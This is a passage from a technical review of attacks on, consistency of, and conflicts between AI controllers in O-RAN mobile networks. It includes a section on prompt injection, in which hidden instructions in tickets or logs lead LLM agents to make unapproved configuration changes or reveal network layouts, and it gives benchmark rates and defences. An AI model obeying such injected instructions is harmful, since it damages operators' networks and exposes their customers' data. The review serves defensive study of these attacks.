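In *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues at Intel (2024) attacked an xApp that decides which cell serves each phone. They simulated five networks, each with six cells and 50 phones, and measured the coverage rate, which is the data rate that 95% of phones reach. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a simple rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

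The xApp scores the possible connections with a neural network and picks the one with the highest score. The attacks altered its inputs so that the scores favoured a few cells, which became overloaded while others had capacity to spare. The damage depended on the attacker's access:

| What the attacker can do | Fall in coverage rate |
|---|---|
| Change the model's inputs directly, by about 6% of their range | 48% |
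| Interfere with all phones' measurements, at the strongest level tested | up to 25% |
| Interfere with all phones' measurements at 9 decibels, knowing the model fully | about 13% |
| The same, without knowing the values the model has learned | about 10% |
| Interfere with 20 of the 50 phones at 20 decibels | 22% |
| Interfere with 10 of the 50 phones at 20 decibels | 15% |

At 9 decibels the interference is about eight times as strong as the receiver's background noise, and at 20 decibels it is a hundred times as strong. The direct attack reduced the coverage rate to 0.16 gigabits per second, below the 0.2 that the simple rule achieved without an attack.

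This doesn't prove that the simple rule is safer. Balakrishnan and colleagues also added interference to the rule's measurements, but they chose it at random, and an attacker who targeted the rule might have done more harm. Under the random interference, the rule's coverage rate rose because its more random choices spread the phones more evenly, but total capacity fell.

Total capacity under the xApp hardly changed during the attack. An operator who monitored only that figure would have seen a healthy network while the phones with the poorest service got much less data.

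Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two defences against interference. *Adversarial training* adds attacked examples to the training data. *Regularised training* penalises the model when a small change in the measurements changes its choice. Both improved the coverage rate by about 15% compared with the undefended model under attack, but only regularised training still helped at the highest levels of interference. If an attack cuts the rate by 25% and a defence then raises the reduced rate by 15%, the rate is still about 14% below normal. For direct attacks on the model's inputs, Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend encrypting telemetry and running the xApp in a protected area of the processor.

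### Jamming a slicing agent

Tashman and Cherkaoui simulated one cell with three network slices: one for mobile broadband, one for services that need very short delays, and one for large numbers of simple machines such as sensors. A reinforcement learning agent decides in each time slot which slices to serve. The cell has 11 blocks of radio capacity per slot. Broadband needs five of them, the low-delay slice three and the machine slice one.

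The jammer can disrupt at most five blocks at a time. It has no access to the agent's internals, but it trains its own model on the radio activity it can observe. Disrupting the broadband slice would have used all five blocks, and the model learned to disrupt the two smaller slices together instead.

Both of those slices then broke their service agreements far more often, while broadband suffered little. Tashman and Cherkaoui show the violation rates only in charts. The increase is partly due to how strict the agreements are. The low-delay slice must have 95% of its requests served over any 20 slots. It makes a request in 40% of slots, or about eight in every 20, so a single failure lowers the share served to 87.5% and breaks the agreement.

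Tashman and Cherkaoui describe the attack as manipulation of the agent, since jamming lowers the reward it learns from, but their figures suggest that the harm came directly from blocked transmissions. The three slices need nine blocks in total and the cell has 11, so the agent could always serve all three. The jamming blocked transmissions whatever the agent decided, and a fixed rule would probably have suffered much the same harm. The experiment is good evidence that a clever jammer with a small budget can break service agreements, but weaker evidence that AI makes this easier.

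The agent recovered after the jamming stopped, quickly for broadband and more slowly for the other two slices. In an earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues, however, the agent learned from falsified rewards and its performance didn't recover. An operator can't assume either outcome for its own controller, and if the controller keeps learning in service, the operator needs a clean earlier version to restore.

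Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test any defences. Shi and colleagues proposed protecting the agent's learning updates or misleading the jammer about what works. *Robust Network Slicing* (2023) describes another defence, also simulated, in which the agents mix several policies so that a jammer can't learn one fixed pattern.

### False telemetry from a malicious cell

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is a legitimate part of the network. In its scenario, several operators share a radio network, and each earns money for the phones its cells serve. A dishonest operator could then profit by making its cell look better than it is.

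The attack targeted traffic steering in the O-RAN Software Community's RIC. One xApp identifies phones with poor service, another predicts how well each neighbouring cell would serve them, and a third decides whether to move them. A malicious cell falsified its reports so that the predictor overestimated how well it would serve phones. The attacker needed to know which steering method the network used and to build an imitation of the predictor. The test used the real RIC software with six simulated cells and 50 simulated phones.

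The malicious cell served 10.61 phones on average, up from 4.27 when its reports were accurate. Aizikovich and colleagues call this 248.5% greater, but 10.61 is 248.5% *of* 4.27, so the increase is about 148%. One neighbouring cell lost 43% of its phones, and about half when two cells sent false reports at once. Aizikovich and colleagues argue that phones moved in this way get worse service, which is plausible, but they measured only which cells the phones moved to.

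The proposed defence is a detector that learns the pattern of unfalsified telemetry for each cell, given the other cells' reports. If one cell reports light traffic when the reports from surrounding cells suggest it should be heavy, the detector marks that cell's report as untrusted. In the test, the detector caught every attack and was 99.2% accurate.

Those results are less reassuring at the scale of a real network. The published scores imply that attacks made up about 18% of the test data and that about 1% of honest reports raised a false alarm. With 10,000 cells and one check a minute, that would be about 140,000 false alarms a day, and since real attacks are presumably rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Aizikovich and colleagues reduced the problem by judging several successive reports together. This removed the false alarms in their test, but it also missed more attacks. They didn't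 test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and designed false reports to evade it.

### Instructions hidden in text

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which an LLM follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in something the AI system will read later, such as a comment on a trouble ticket, without ever using the system themselves.

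*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now send commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. An LLM, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

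A filter can block known phrases, and training can make a model less likely to obey instructions in data. But an attacker can reword an instruction in more ways than any filter can list. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do.

Network operations involve a lot of text from untrusted sources. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) contrasts older controllers, which take a fixed set of numbers, with LLM agents, which read system logs, output from several vendors' software and information supplied by phones. The paper favours LLM agents but calls this exposure to untrusted input perhaps the most critical barrier to using them. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how users can also attack a model directly by asking questions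 designed to extract network layouts or customer records.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work. In each of its 80 scenarios, an agent has an ordinary task, such as investigating lost data, and reads a ticket, log or message with a hidden instruction. Half of the instructions were blatant, and the rest were plausible, such as a false claim that a manager had approved a change. Three small language models each chose one action per scenario from six simulated tools. An action counted as unsafe if, for example, it changed the configuration without real approval or exposed the network's layout.

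| Defence | Unsafe actions, blatant attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the text | 5% | 15% | 10% |
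| Ban on all configuration changes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Fixed check of approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences that relied on the model's judgement helped, but all let some attacks through, and results varied greatly between models. With markers around the text, Llama 3.1 took unsafe actions in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 48.75%. The total ban also blocked every legitimate change and still let agents reveal the network's layout.

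The fixed check is ordinary software outside the model. Before a configuration change, it looks up whether someone has approved that change for that device and time. It allowed all the legitimate changes. It didn't make the models harder to mislead, since it had to block 82.5% of their proposals, the same share that had been unsafe with no defence. Its perfect score is largely due to the design of the test, in which no attacker could alter the approval records and no attack had a matching approval.

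Shayoni and colleagues used small, older models and invented scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to the stronger models that operators now use. The advantage of a fixed check is more general, because the check doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion. But a controller at Level 4 makes changes without individual approval, so an operator would have to replace the approval record with limits set in advance. A harmful change within those limits would still pass the check.

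False information can also do harm without containing any instruction. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent looks for upcoming events on social media. If someone posted about an invented concert there, a filter for hidden commands would find nothing to remove. The agent would have to check the event against a source that the same person couldn't also have written.

### Is the assumed access realistic?

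Some of these attacks need access that a well-run network would deny. Anyone who can rewrite an xApp's inputs may also be able to send harmful commands directly, without a subtle attack on the model. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer, however. The 48% loss in the Intel experiment is therefore best read as a worst case. Radio interference attacks cause smaller losses but need far less access. Even in those experiments, the attacker is assumed to know roughly how the xApp works and to have precise control over the interference at many phones.

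The malicious cell scenario assumes a business arrangement as well as a technical one. Aizikovich and colleagues cite network sharing between Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica in Germany, and between Vodafone and Orange in Spain. Those agreements show that rivals share equipment, but not that they let each other's cells send data to a common RIC or that they pay by the number of phones served. A criminal who compromised a cell through its supplier could mount the same attack within a single operator's network.

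*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) best answers the objection, because it describes attacks that need no access to the model itself. The attacks worked against an xApp that identifies interference, on a physical 4G and 5G testbed with real radio signals, and against an rApp that saves power, on a commercial test emulator. Adversarial training and another standard defence didn't stop them. Prompt injection may need even less access, since in some companies any customer can put text into a trouble ticket.

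None of these papers reports an attack on an operator's live network. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because operators rarely publish failures of their AI systems and such an attack can look like ordinary congestion.

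## Consistency of one system's outputs

A controller can give different answers to the same problem even in ordinary conditions, with nobody attacking it. For example, an LLM agent might attribute a slow cell to an overloaded link and recommend rerouting traffic. If an engineer gives it the same alarms and logs an hour later, it might attribute the problem to a badly tilted antenna, and the engineer can't tell from the answers alone which one to act on.

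A single system can be consistent in three ways:

- *Repeatability* means that the same input gives the same output. The agent above lacks it.
- *Invariance* means that equivalent inputs give equivalent outputs. "Keep delay on the ambulance slice below 20 milliseconds" and "The ambulance slice needs a delay under 20 ms" should produce the same settings.
- *Version stability* means that a retrained or updated model keeps the behaviour operators rely on. If an energy-saving controller has always kept the cell beside a hospital awake, its next version should too.

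Outputs don't have to match word for word to be consistent. The same commands in a different order may configure a router identically. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they change something relevant to the process. In a network, the differences that matter are usually those that change the settings in force.

A consistent system can still be wrong. For example, a controller that puts the cell serving a hospital into sleep mode every night makes the same mistake each time. But inconsistency limits how often a system can be right. If an agent diagnoses the same fault many times, naming one cause in 60% of runs and another in 40%, and only one of them is correct, it is right at most 60% of the time.

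A controller should also change its output when conditions change. The same request may need different settings at 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. because network load is part of the input, so a fair test of repeatability replays stored telemetry. A new version may change some behaviour on purpose, so the operator has to decide beforehand what should stay the same. A controller that is consistent in all three ways can still conflict with another controller that manages the same cells.

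### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token i a score z<sub>i</sub>, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

The software then draws one token at random. The *temperature*, T, controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives "interference" a probability of 60% and "overload" 40%. At T = 0.2, the odds in favor of "interference" rise from 1.5:1 to about 7.6:1, so the model still writes "overload" in about 12% of runs. In an agent, this difference in one token can lead to larger differences later, because the suspected cause determines which logs the agent reads next.

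At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. But *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* reports that repeated calls may differ under settings intended to be deterministic, and it cites research into numerical causes. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the grouping can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The resulting error is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores has the higher score.

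Different hardware and low-level software can also produce different results. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), which treats a model's test score S as a random quantity, splits its variance accordingly:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

Here C is the hardware and software configuration. The first term is the average variation between runs on one configuration, and the second is the variation between configurations. An operator who repeats a test a hundred times on one server learns nothing about how the outputs will change if the supplier moves the model to different chips.

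The wording of an input affects the scores, so it can change the answer even in a system that always gives the same output for the same input. Ericsson notes that LLMs can be sensitive to phrasing and that their performance falls as the input gets longer. A paragraph of harmless background in a trouble ticket might therefore affect the diagnosis.

In reinforcement learning, much of the variation arises in training. The agent typically starts with random internal values and tries out actions partly at random. A number called the *seed* fixes the sequence of random choices. Two agents trained with the same simulator and reward but different seeds may learn different policies. One might put cell A to sleep at night and send its traffic to cell B, while the other does the reverse and saves just as much power. Each agent may give repeatable outputs once training ends, but retraining may produce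 a policy that switches off a cell that previously stayed on, such as one beside a hospital.

Suppliers may also change a cloud-hosted model without notice while keeping its name, as Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*. An operator could then see new behaviour even though its own staff had changed nothing.

### The same fault ten times

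Suppose an agent handles a particular fault correctly in 95% of independent runs. The chance that it handles the fault correctly ten times running is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%

If the fault occurs ten times in a month, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong repair.

A deterministic system that always handles 95% of fault types correctly and always fails on the other 5% has the same average score. But in ten attempts at any one fault type, it is right either every time or never.

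The deterministic system is much easier to test. With 200 fault types, one test of each reveals all ten that it can't handle, and the operator can send those to engineers. The random agent would also fail about ten of these tests, but probably a different ten the next time. A tester needs 59 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails on one particular fault less than 5% of the time. Testing all 200 types this way takes 11,800 runs.

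The random agent also makes incidents harder to investigate. Engineers who replay a fault on the deterministic system see the failure immediately and can change one input at a time to find its cause. The random agent repeats its failure in only one replay in 20, so there is a 60% chance that ten replays will all run without it. Unless the engineers have a record of the original run, they might then wrongly conclude that the agent was not at fault. They would have just as much trouble proving that a repair to the agent had worked.

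This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of determinism. It assumes that an operator can list the fault types and that the system receives the same input for every fault of one type. Real faults differ in load, timing and the number of alarms, and a deterministic system without invariance may handle one fault correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Random failure also has an advantage, because a second attempt will probably succeed.

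### Tests of fault diagnosis

Evidence from fault diagnosis suggests that many LLM errors aren't random. In *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025) simulated cases in which the download speed of a phone in a moving car fell below 600 megabits per second. The model had to choose one of eight causes, such as an antenna tilted too far down or badly set handover thresholds. The team, most of whom work for the equipment maker Huawei, collected four answers per case and scored them individually and by majority vote. They also repeated the test after changing superficial features, such as the numbering of the causes and the order of the tables.

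| Model | Single answer | Vote of four | Single answer, reordered input | Vote of four, reordered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, general-purpose | 12.05% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| QwQ 32B, trained for reasoning | 33.62% | 39% | 32.14% | 38.86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on these faults | 87.01% | 88.89% | 77.95% | 80.32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on these faults | 95.86% | 96.18% | 93.23% | 95.02% |

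The best model's 95.86% is close to the 95% in the example. If each answer had an independent 95.86% chance of being right, at least three of the four answers would be right in about 99% of cases, and the vote would score at least that much. It scored only 96.18%, so most of the errors must recur on the same cases, which makes this model more like the system that always fails on certain faults. This is an inference from averages, since Sana and colleagues don't report how often the four answers agreed.

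Reordering the input lowered the specialised 7B model's score by nine points and the 32B model's by less than three. The share of diagnoses that changed was probably larger, because some wrong answers may have become right. An operator could see the same effect after a software update that only rearranged a table.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai et al., 2026), a newer and more realistic test, provides little evidence about repeatability. It gave LLM agents 234 tasks based on real maintenance cases. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found the complete cause in 60 of 126 fault cases, compared with 102 for human experts. Each agent attempted each task once, and the published margins of error cover differences between tasks rather than between runs. The results therefore don't show whether the agent would solve the same 60 cases every time. An operator could learn which cases to give it only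 if its successes were repeatable.

In *TelcoAgent-Bench*, Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues (2026) measure consistency more directly. They wrote 49 scenarios, such as a fall in download speed, and generated 30 variations of each with different measurements. The correct sequence of diagnostic tools is the same for every variation of a scenario. To compare two runs, they count the additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer one. If one run uses three tools and another skips the middle one, the difference is 1/3. The average over all pairs of runs is the *sequence dispersion*, which is zero for an agent that always takes the same steps.

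Bariah and colleagues conclude that recent models understand telecom problems reasonably well but usually struggle to follow the required steps and to behave stably across variations. Their overall reliability score combines two measures, dispersion and agreement with the correct sequence, so an agent that always takes the same wrong steps rightly gets a low score. But an operator would need the separate figures to know whether a low score came from inconsistency or a consistent mistake.

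### Tests of configuration and intent translation

Menezes and colleagues ran the most thorough repeated test, though on a narrow task. Five cloud-hosted LLMs translated a structured description of the desired settings into commands for network switches from Cisco, Huawei and Arista. Each model attempted each of 15 scenarios ten times at a temperature of 0.2. A panel of three smaller LLMs judged whether the commands matched the description.

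| Model | Correct runs out of 150 | Wrong configurations | Runs without a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 149 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 142 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 121 | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

All of Claude's missing results came from an outage at its provider, which began in the seventh of the ten rounds. An operator that depends on a cloud model is exposed to such outages, however consistent the model's outputs are.

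Only 12 of the 667 properly judged runs produced a wrong configuration, but 11 of those were for Huawei equipment. DeepSeek was right in all 100 runs for Cisco and Arista but in only 21 of 50 for Huawei. An average over all three manufacturers would hide this difference, and testing only Cisco equipment would miss it regardless of the number of runs.

The judges were inconsistent too, disagreeing in 225 of the 667 runs, about a third, usually because one reported a structural problem and the other two did not. Some of the apparent instability in such tests therefore comes from the measurement. *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025) found a similar complication after putting each question to the Gemma and DeepSeek models 20 times. DeepSeek's wording varied less between runs, but an LLM judge gave steadier scores to Gemma's answers.

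Rewording clearly affects *intent translation*, in which a model turns an operator's request into requirements that software can enforce. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) used 716 requests about where to run a service in a small group of servers. A good translator should reject 195 of these as invalid, for example because they demanded processor use both below 40% and above 80%. With the original short wording, the best set-up rejected 191 of the 195.

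Ahmed and colleagues then rewrote every request in three ways: with added background and polite phrases, in a different order, and as a hasty list with typing errors. They tested four small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, each with four kinds of instructions. Rewording lowered the rejection rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Reordering and hasty lists hid contradictions, while the added background and polite phrases made broken fragments look like normal requests. Accuracy on valid requests fell in 14 combinations, by up to 9.4 points.

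Each model answered each wording once, so random variation may explain some individual changes, but it is unlikely to explain a fall in 15 of the 16 combinations. A human reviewer agreed with 95% of a sample of the rewritten requests, so rewriting may have changed the meaning of a few. The result is still worrying for operators, because engineers in a hurry are likely to write untidy requests and make mistakes in them.

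Small models are attractive because operators can run them on their own equipment, but their outputs may be less repeatable. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same general-knowledge and medical multiple-choice questions ten times. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered only 50–80% of the questions consistently at low temperatures. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters appeared much more consistent. The questions weren't about telecommunications, so these percentages may not apply to network tasks.

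There is little evidence about controllers on live mobile networks. These studies used simulated faults, recorded equipment outputs, switches and a small group of servers. None of them tested a reinforcement learning controller or measured stability across successive versions of one model. Menezes and colleagues list repeating their test over time as future work.

### Remedies and their costs

*Fixed templates* reduce variation in wording. An engineer fills in a form with fields for the slice, the measurement and the limit, and the model returns its answer in a fixed format. Menezes and colleagues used structured input of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues kept free-text requests but fixed the output format. They found that including a few worked examples in the instructions also helped. Rewording lowered the rejection rate by 8.7–18.8 points without examples, and by 4.4–11.4 points with them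 for both Qwen models and the larger Gemma.

With templates, someone has to design a form for each kind of request and update it when services change. Engineers also lose some of the flexibility that made an LLM attractive, and a model can still put a wrong value in a correctly formatted field.

*Voting* runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. If each run is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, at least two of three runs are right 99.3% of the time. The chance of ten correct results in a row rises from 60% to 93%. Voting can't correct an error that recurs in most runs, which is why it added only 0.3 points to the best model's score in the study by Sana and colleagues. Voting lowered the score of the general-purpose 7B model, which was usually wrong even without it.

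Each additional vote requires more computation. Codex with GPT-5.5 used about 476,500 tokens per fault diagnosis in CTBench, so three runs would use about 1.4 million. The runs can happen in parallel, but an agent must vote on proposals before it changes anything, because it can't apply three different repairs to a live cell and then choose one. Votes are easier to count when the answer is one of eight causes than when it is a long configuration.

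If the runs disagree, the operator can send the case to an engineer. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) investigates the related idea of using the model's own uncertainty to rank configurations by risk before deployment.

Validation checks each output before it reaches the network. It can stop some bad outputs but doesn't make the model more consistent. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* notes that existing methods rely on separate validation tools such as Batfish, which analyses configurations. *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from SNS JU, the EU's 6G research partnership, describes testing each AI decision on a virtual copy of the network first. The operator has to pay for the copy and keep it accurate.

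LLMs are poor validators on their own. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether LLMs could spot requests that conflicted with existing security policies in simulated campus, company and wide-area networks. Fine-tuned models missed 35–48% of the conflicts, mainly because they couldn't reliably find the relevant facts, such as which group a user belonged to. When the model had to look up those facts in a current record of the network, the share of missed conflicts fell by more than 30 percentage points.

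LLM validators also use a lot of compute. In the test by Menezes and colleagues, they accounted for 81–82% of all tokens for most models. Ordinary software needs less compute and returns the same result each time, and Ahmed and colleagues recommend it for checking values and contradictions. But engineers have to write its rules, and it can catch only the errors those rules cover.

*Version pinning* keeps the controller unchanged until the operator updates it. For an LLM agent, the operator needs to pin the model, its instructions, the temperature, the tools and the software that runs the model, because a change to any of them can alter the output. Pinning prevents silent updates but doesn't remove random sampling. The operator also misses improvements and security fixes, and a pinned forecasting model becomes less accurate as traffic patterns change.

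A cloud supplier may retire the pinned version, so the surest method is for the operator to run the model itself. For small models this needn't use much electricity. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a dedicated graphics processor translating 10,000 requests a day uses 2.5–3.2 kilowatt-hours daily, most of it while idle. The operator also has to buy the hardware and employ people to maintain it.

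*Regression tests* check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The operator keeps a set of past cases with the right outcomes and runs each new version on them before deployment. Comparing average scores isn't enough. If the old version solves 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one solves 960, the new version may have fixed 40 cases and broken 30. The operator should look at those 30 one by one, especially if staff no longer check such cases because the old version always got them right.

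These tests need many runs because results vary randomly. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs of one case without a failure, and one that has declined to 90% still has a 35% chance. Ten runs of a single case are therefore too few to detect that decline reliably. Even ten runs of each of 200 faults would take about 950 million tokens for every new version, at the rate Codex used tokens in CTBench.

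Preparing the cases also takes experts' time. Fifteen senior engineers wrote the tasks for CTBench. Yan and colleagues kept 234 of them, and 154 of those needed revision before the engineer who wrote the task and the reviewer agreed. An operator would have to review its own cases again whenever a network change made the old answers wrong.

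## Conflicts between AI systems controlling the same network

An operator can test two controllers separately, find both reliable and consistent, and still get erratic behaviour when they run together. Each controller changes the conditions the other responds to. A controller that always makes the same decision for the same telemetry will keep changing its decision if another controller keeps changing the telemetry.

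### Three types of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict between applications:

- In a *direct conflict*, two applications set the same parameter. In an example from Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, a load-balancing xApp assigns a phone to a quiet cell while a quality xApp assigns it to the cell with the strongest signal.
- In an *indirect conflict*, the applications set different parameters that affect the same result. One xApp may lower a cell's power to save electricity while another keeps phones connected to that cell, so their data rates fall.
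- In an *implicit conflict*, the applications affect each other through a link that nobody knew about in advance.

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit conflict found on a working test cell. One xApp held a phone's download speed near 2 megabits per second. Another was meant to cap the phone's coding rate, which determines how much data each radio signal carries. According to the catalogue, the two xApps had no parameter or performance measure in common. But both wrote to the same control record, and the speed limiter's routine update erased the cap every time, so the cap had no effect. It worked when the speed limiter was not running.

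*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two only by whether anyone can observe the link. By that definition, the erased cap became an indirect conflict once Li and colleagues explained it. Researchers also define implicit conflicts differently, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable.

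Some conflicts are between the goals themselves. If one request limits a phone to 2 megabits per second and another guarantees it at least 3, no choice of applications can satisfy both. An rApp and an xApp can also conflict, for example when the rApp sets a policy to save energy and the xApp acts to cut delay.

### An oscillation between two carriers

Many base stations transmit on several *carriers*, which are separate frequency bands, and can switch one off to save electricity. Suppose carriers A and B have equal capacity, with A at 50% load and B at 15%. An energy application switches B off when B's load is below 20%. A quality application switches B on when A's load is above 60%.

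1. B's load is 15%, so the energy application switches B off.
2. B's phones move to A, and A's load rises to 65%.
3. A's load is now above 60%, so the quality application switches B on.
4. The loads return to 50% and 15%, and the cycle repeats.

If B switches on or off once a minute, it switches 1,440 times a day while demand stays constant. Phones have to change carriers each time, and some may lose their connections. This is a direct conflict, because both applications decide whether B is on. Testing either application separately would show nothing wrong.

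If a and b are the loads with both carriers on, the cycle occurs when

b < T<sub>off</sub> and a + b > T<sub>on</sub>

where T<sub>off</sub> is the energy application's threshold and T<sub>on</sub> the quality application's.

*A wider gap between the thresholds* can stop the cycle. Because b is below T<sub>off</sub>, the total can't exceed T<sub>on</sub> if a is at most T<sub>on</sub> − T<sub>off</sub>. The gap is now 40 points and A's own load is 50%, so the cycle can occur. Raising T<sub>on</sub> to 70% stops it. B then stays off and A runs at 65%, with less spare capacity for a sudden crowd. Lowering T<sub>off</sub> to 10% also stops the cycle, but B stays on and the operator saves no electricity. Neither change prevents the cycle at every load. With T<sub>on</sub> at 70%, the cycle returns if A's own load rises to 58%, because the total is then 73%.

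*A waiting time* slows the cycle. If B has to stay on or off for at least 30 minutes after each change, it changes at most 48 times a day. However, a crowd that arrives just after B switches off may have to share A for half an hour. The operator could apply the wait only to switching off, so that B can come back at once, but B would then be on for about 30 of every 31 minutes and most of the energy saving would disappear.

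*A shared objective* removes the disagreement. Suppose both applications minimise the same total penalty, in which running B adds 10 points and each percentage point of load on A above 60% adds 1. Keeping B off adds 5 points and keeping it on adds 10, so both applications keep it off. If each percentage point of excess load adds 3 instead, keeping B off adds 15 points and both applications keep it on. Somebody has to decide how much congestion to accept to save a unit of electricity, and both suppliers have to build that decision into their products. With the original penalties, the better choice changes when A's load with B off reaches 70%. A load that hovers around that point could still switch B on and off repeatedly, so a gap between the on and off thresholds or a waiting time remains useful.

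A real network has many more settings than this example, and its control loops run at different speeds. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes formal guarantees of stability as difficult under these conditions. It recommends limits on how often, how far and how widely controllers can change settings, along with damping and a way to decide between competing controllers.

### PACIFISTA's tests before deployment

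Brach del Prever and colleagues built PACIFISTA to predict conflicts before an operator installs an application. It runs each application in a test environment and records how often the application chooses each setting and what performance results. It then compares these profiles. If F<sub>1</sub>(x) is the share of the time that a measurement is at or below x under one application, and F<sub>2</sub>(x) is the same for another, the distance between them is

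√( (1/L) ∫ |F<sub>1</sub>(x) − F<sub>2</sub>(x)| dx )

where L is the range of the measurement. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and at most 1. PACIFISTA combines the distances for several performance measures into a severity score, and the operator sets the highest score it will accept.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested eight xApps on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station and six users. Five of the xApps divided capacity among three network slices, drawing a new allocation every 250 milliseconds from a fixed random distribution. One of these favoured the broadband slice. Adding an xApp with fairly similar preferences cut that slice's data rate by 16%, and the pair had a severity score of 0.21. Adding the xApp with the most different preferences cut the rate by 32%, with a score of 0.59. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a loss of about 50% for this second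 pair and don't explain the difference. The allocation also fluctuated more when the xApps' preferences were further apart.

A limit of 0.25 would have allowed the first pair and blocked the second. But a single score can hide which slices gain and which lose. The addition that reduced the broadband slice's data rate by 16% also gave the low-delay slice 51% more capacity and cut its queue of waiting data by 84%.

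These losses show how opposing settings affect a network, but they are weak evidence about AI, because the five xApps didn't learn or react to conditions. The other three were reinforcement learning agents with a common goal. Their profiles generally differed little, which supports the idea that shared objectives reduce conflict, but Brach del Prever and colleagues give no performance figures for running them together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) adds that PACIFISTA can't predict the performance of a combination, so an operator can't check whether a prediction came true.

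### What separate tests can't reveal

A more basic weakness of profiling applications separately is that it can miss conflicts caused by their combined actions. For example, two energy applications might each control one of two neighbouring cells and put it to sleep at night because the other cell can cover the area. Their profiles could be identical, with a severity score of zero, yet together they would leave the area without service. PACIFISTA can also profile a group of applications as if it were one, but this would expose the problem only if someone tested that group.

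Fang and colleagues prove the general point. They write the next state of the network as a sum,

s<sub>t+1</sub> = f<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>A</sub> + f<sub>B</sub> + f<sub>AB</sub> + noise

where f<sub>0</sub> is what happens without either application, f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are their separate effects, and f<sub>AB</sub> is the extra effect of running both. Suppose 1% of calls drop when both cells are awake and 2% when either one sleeps. Adding the separate effects predicts 3% when both sleep. If the true figure is 60%, f<sub>AB</sub> is 57 points. But f<sub>AB</sub> is zero in every separate test, so any value of it fits the data equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

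ZODIAC therefore has to assume that f<sub>AB</sub> stays within some limit. It learns how each application and the network behave from separate runs, then searches for conditions in which the two applications would clash. Engineers can replay these conditions in a simulator. Fang and colleagues tested it on pairs of reinforcement learning xApps, each trained without the other, in a simulated network with three base stations and five phones. They checked ZODIAC's 20 most severe predictions in each run:

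| Type of conflict | Predictions confirmed, ZODIAC | Predictions confirmed, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 91% | 11.5% |
| Indirect | 82.5% | 12% |
| Implicit | 78% | 7.5% |

In a more realistic 5G simulator, used only for a direct conflict, 75% of ZODIAC's predictions were correct. The method is good at finding the rare conditions in which a suspected conflict appears.

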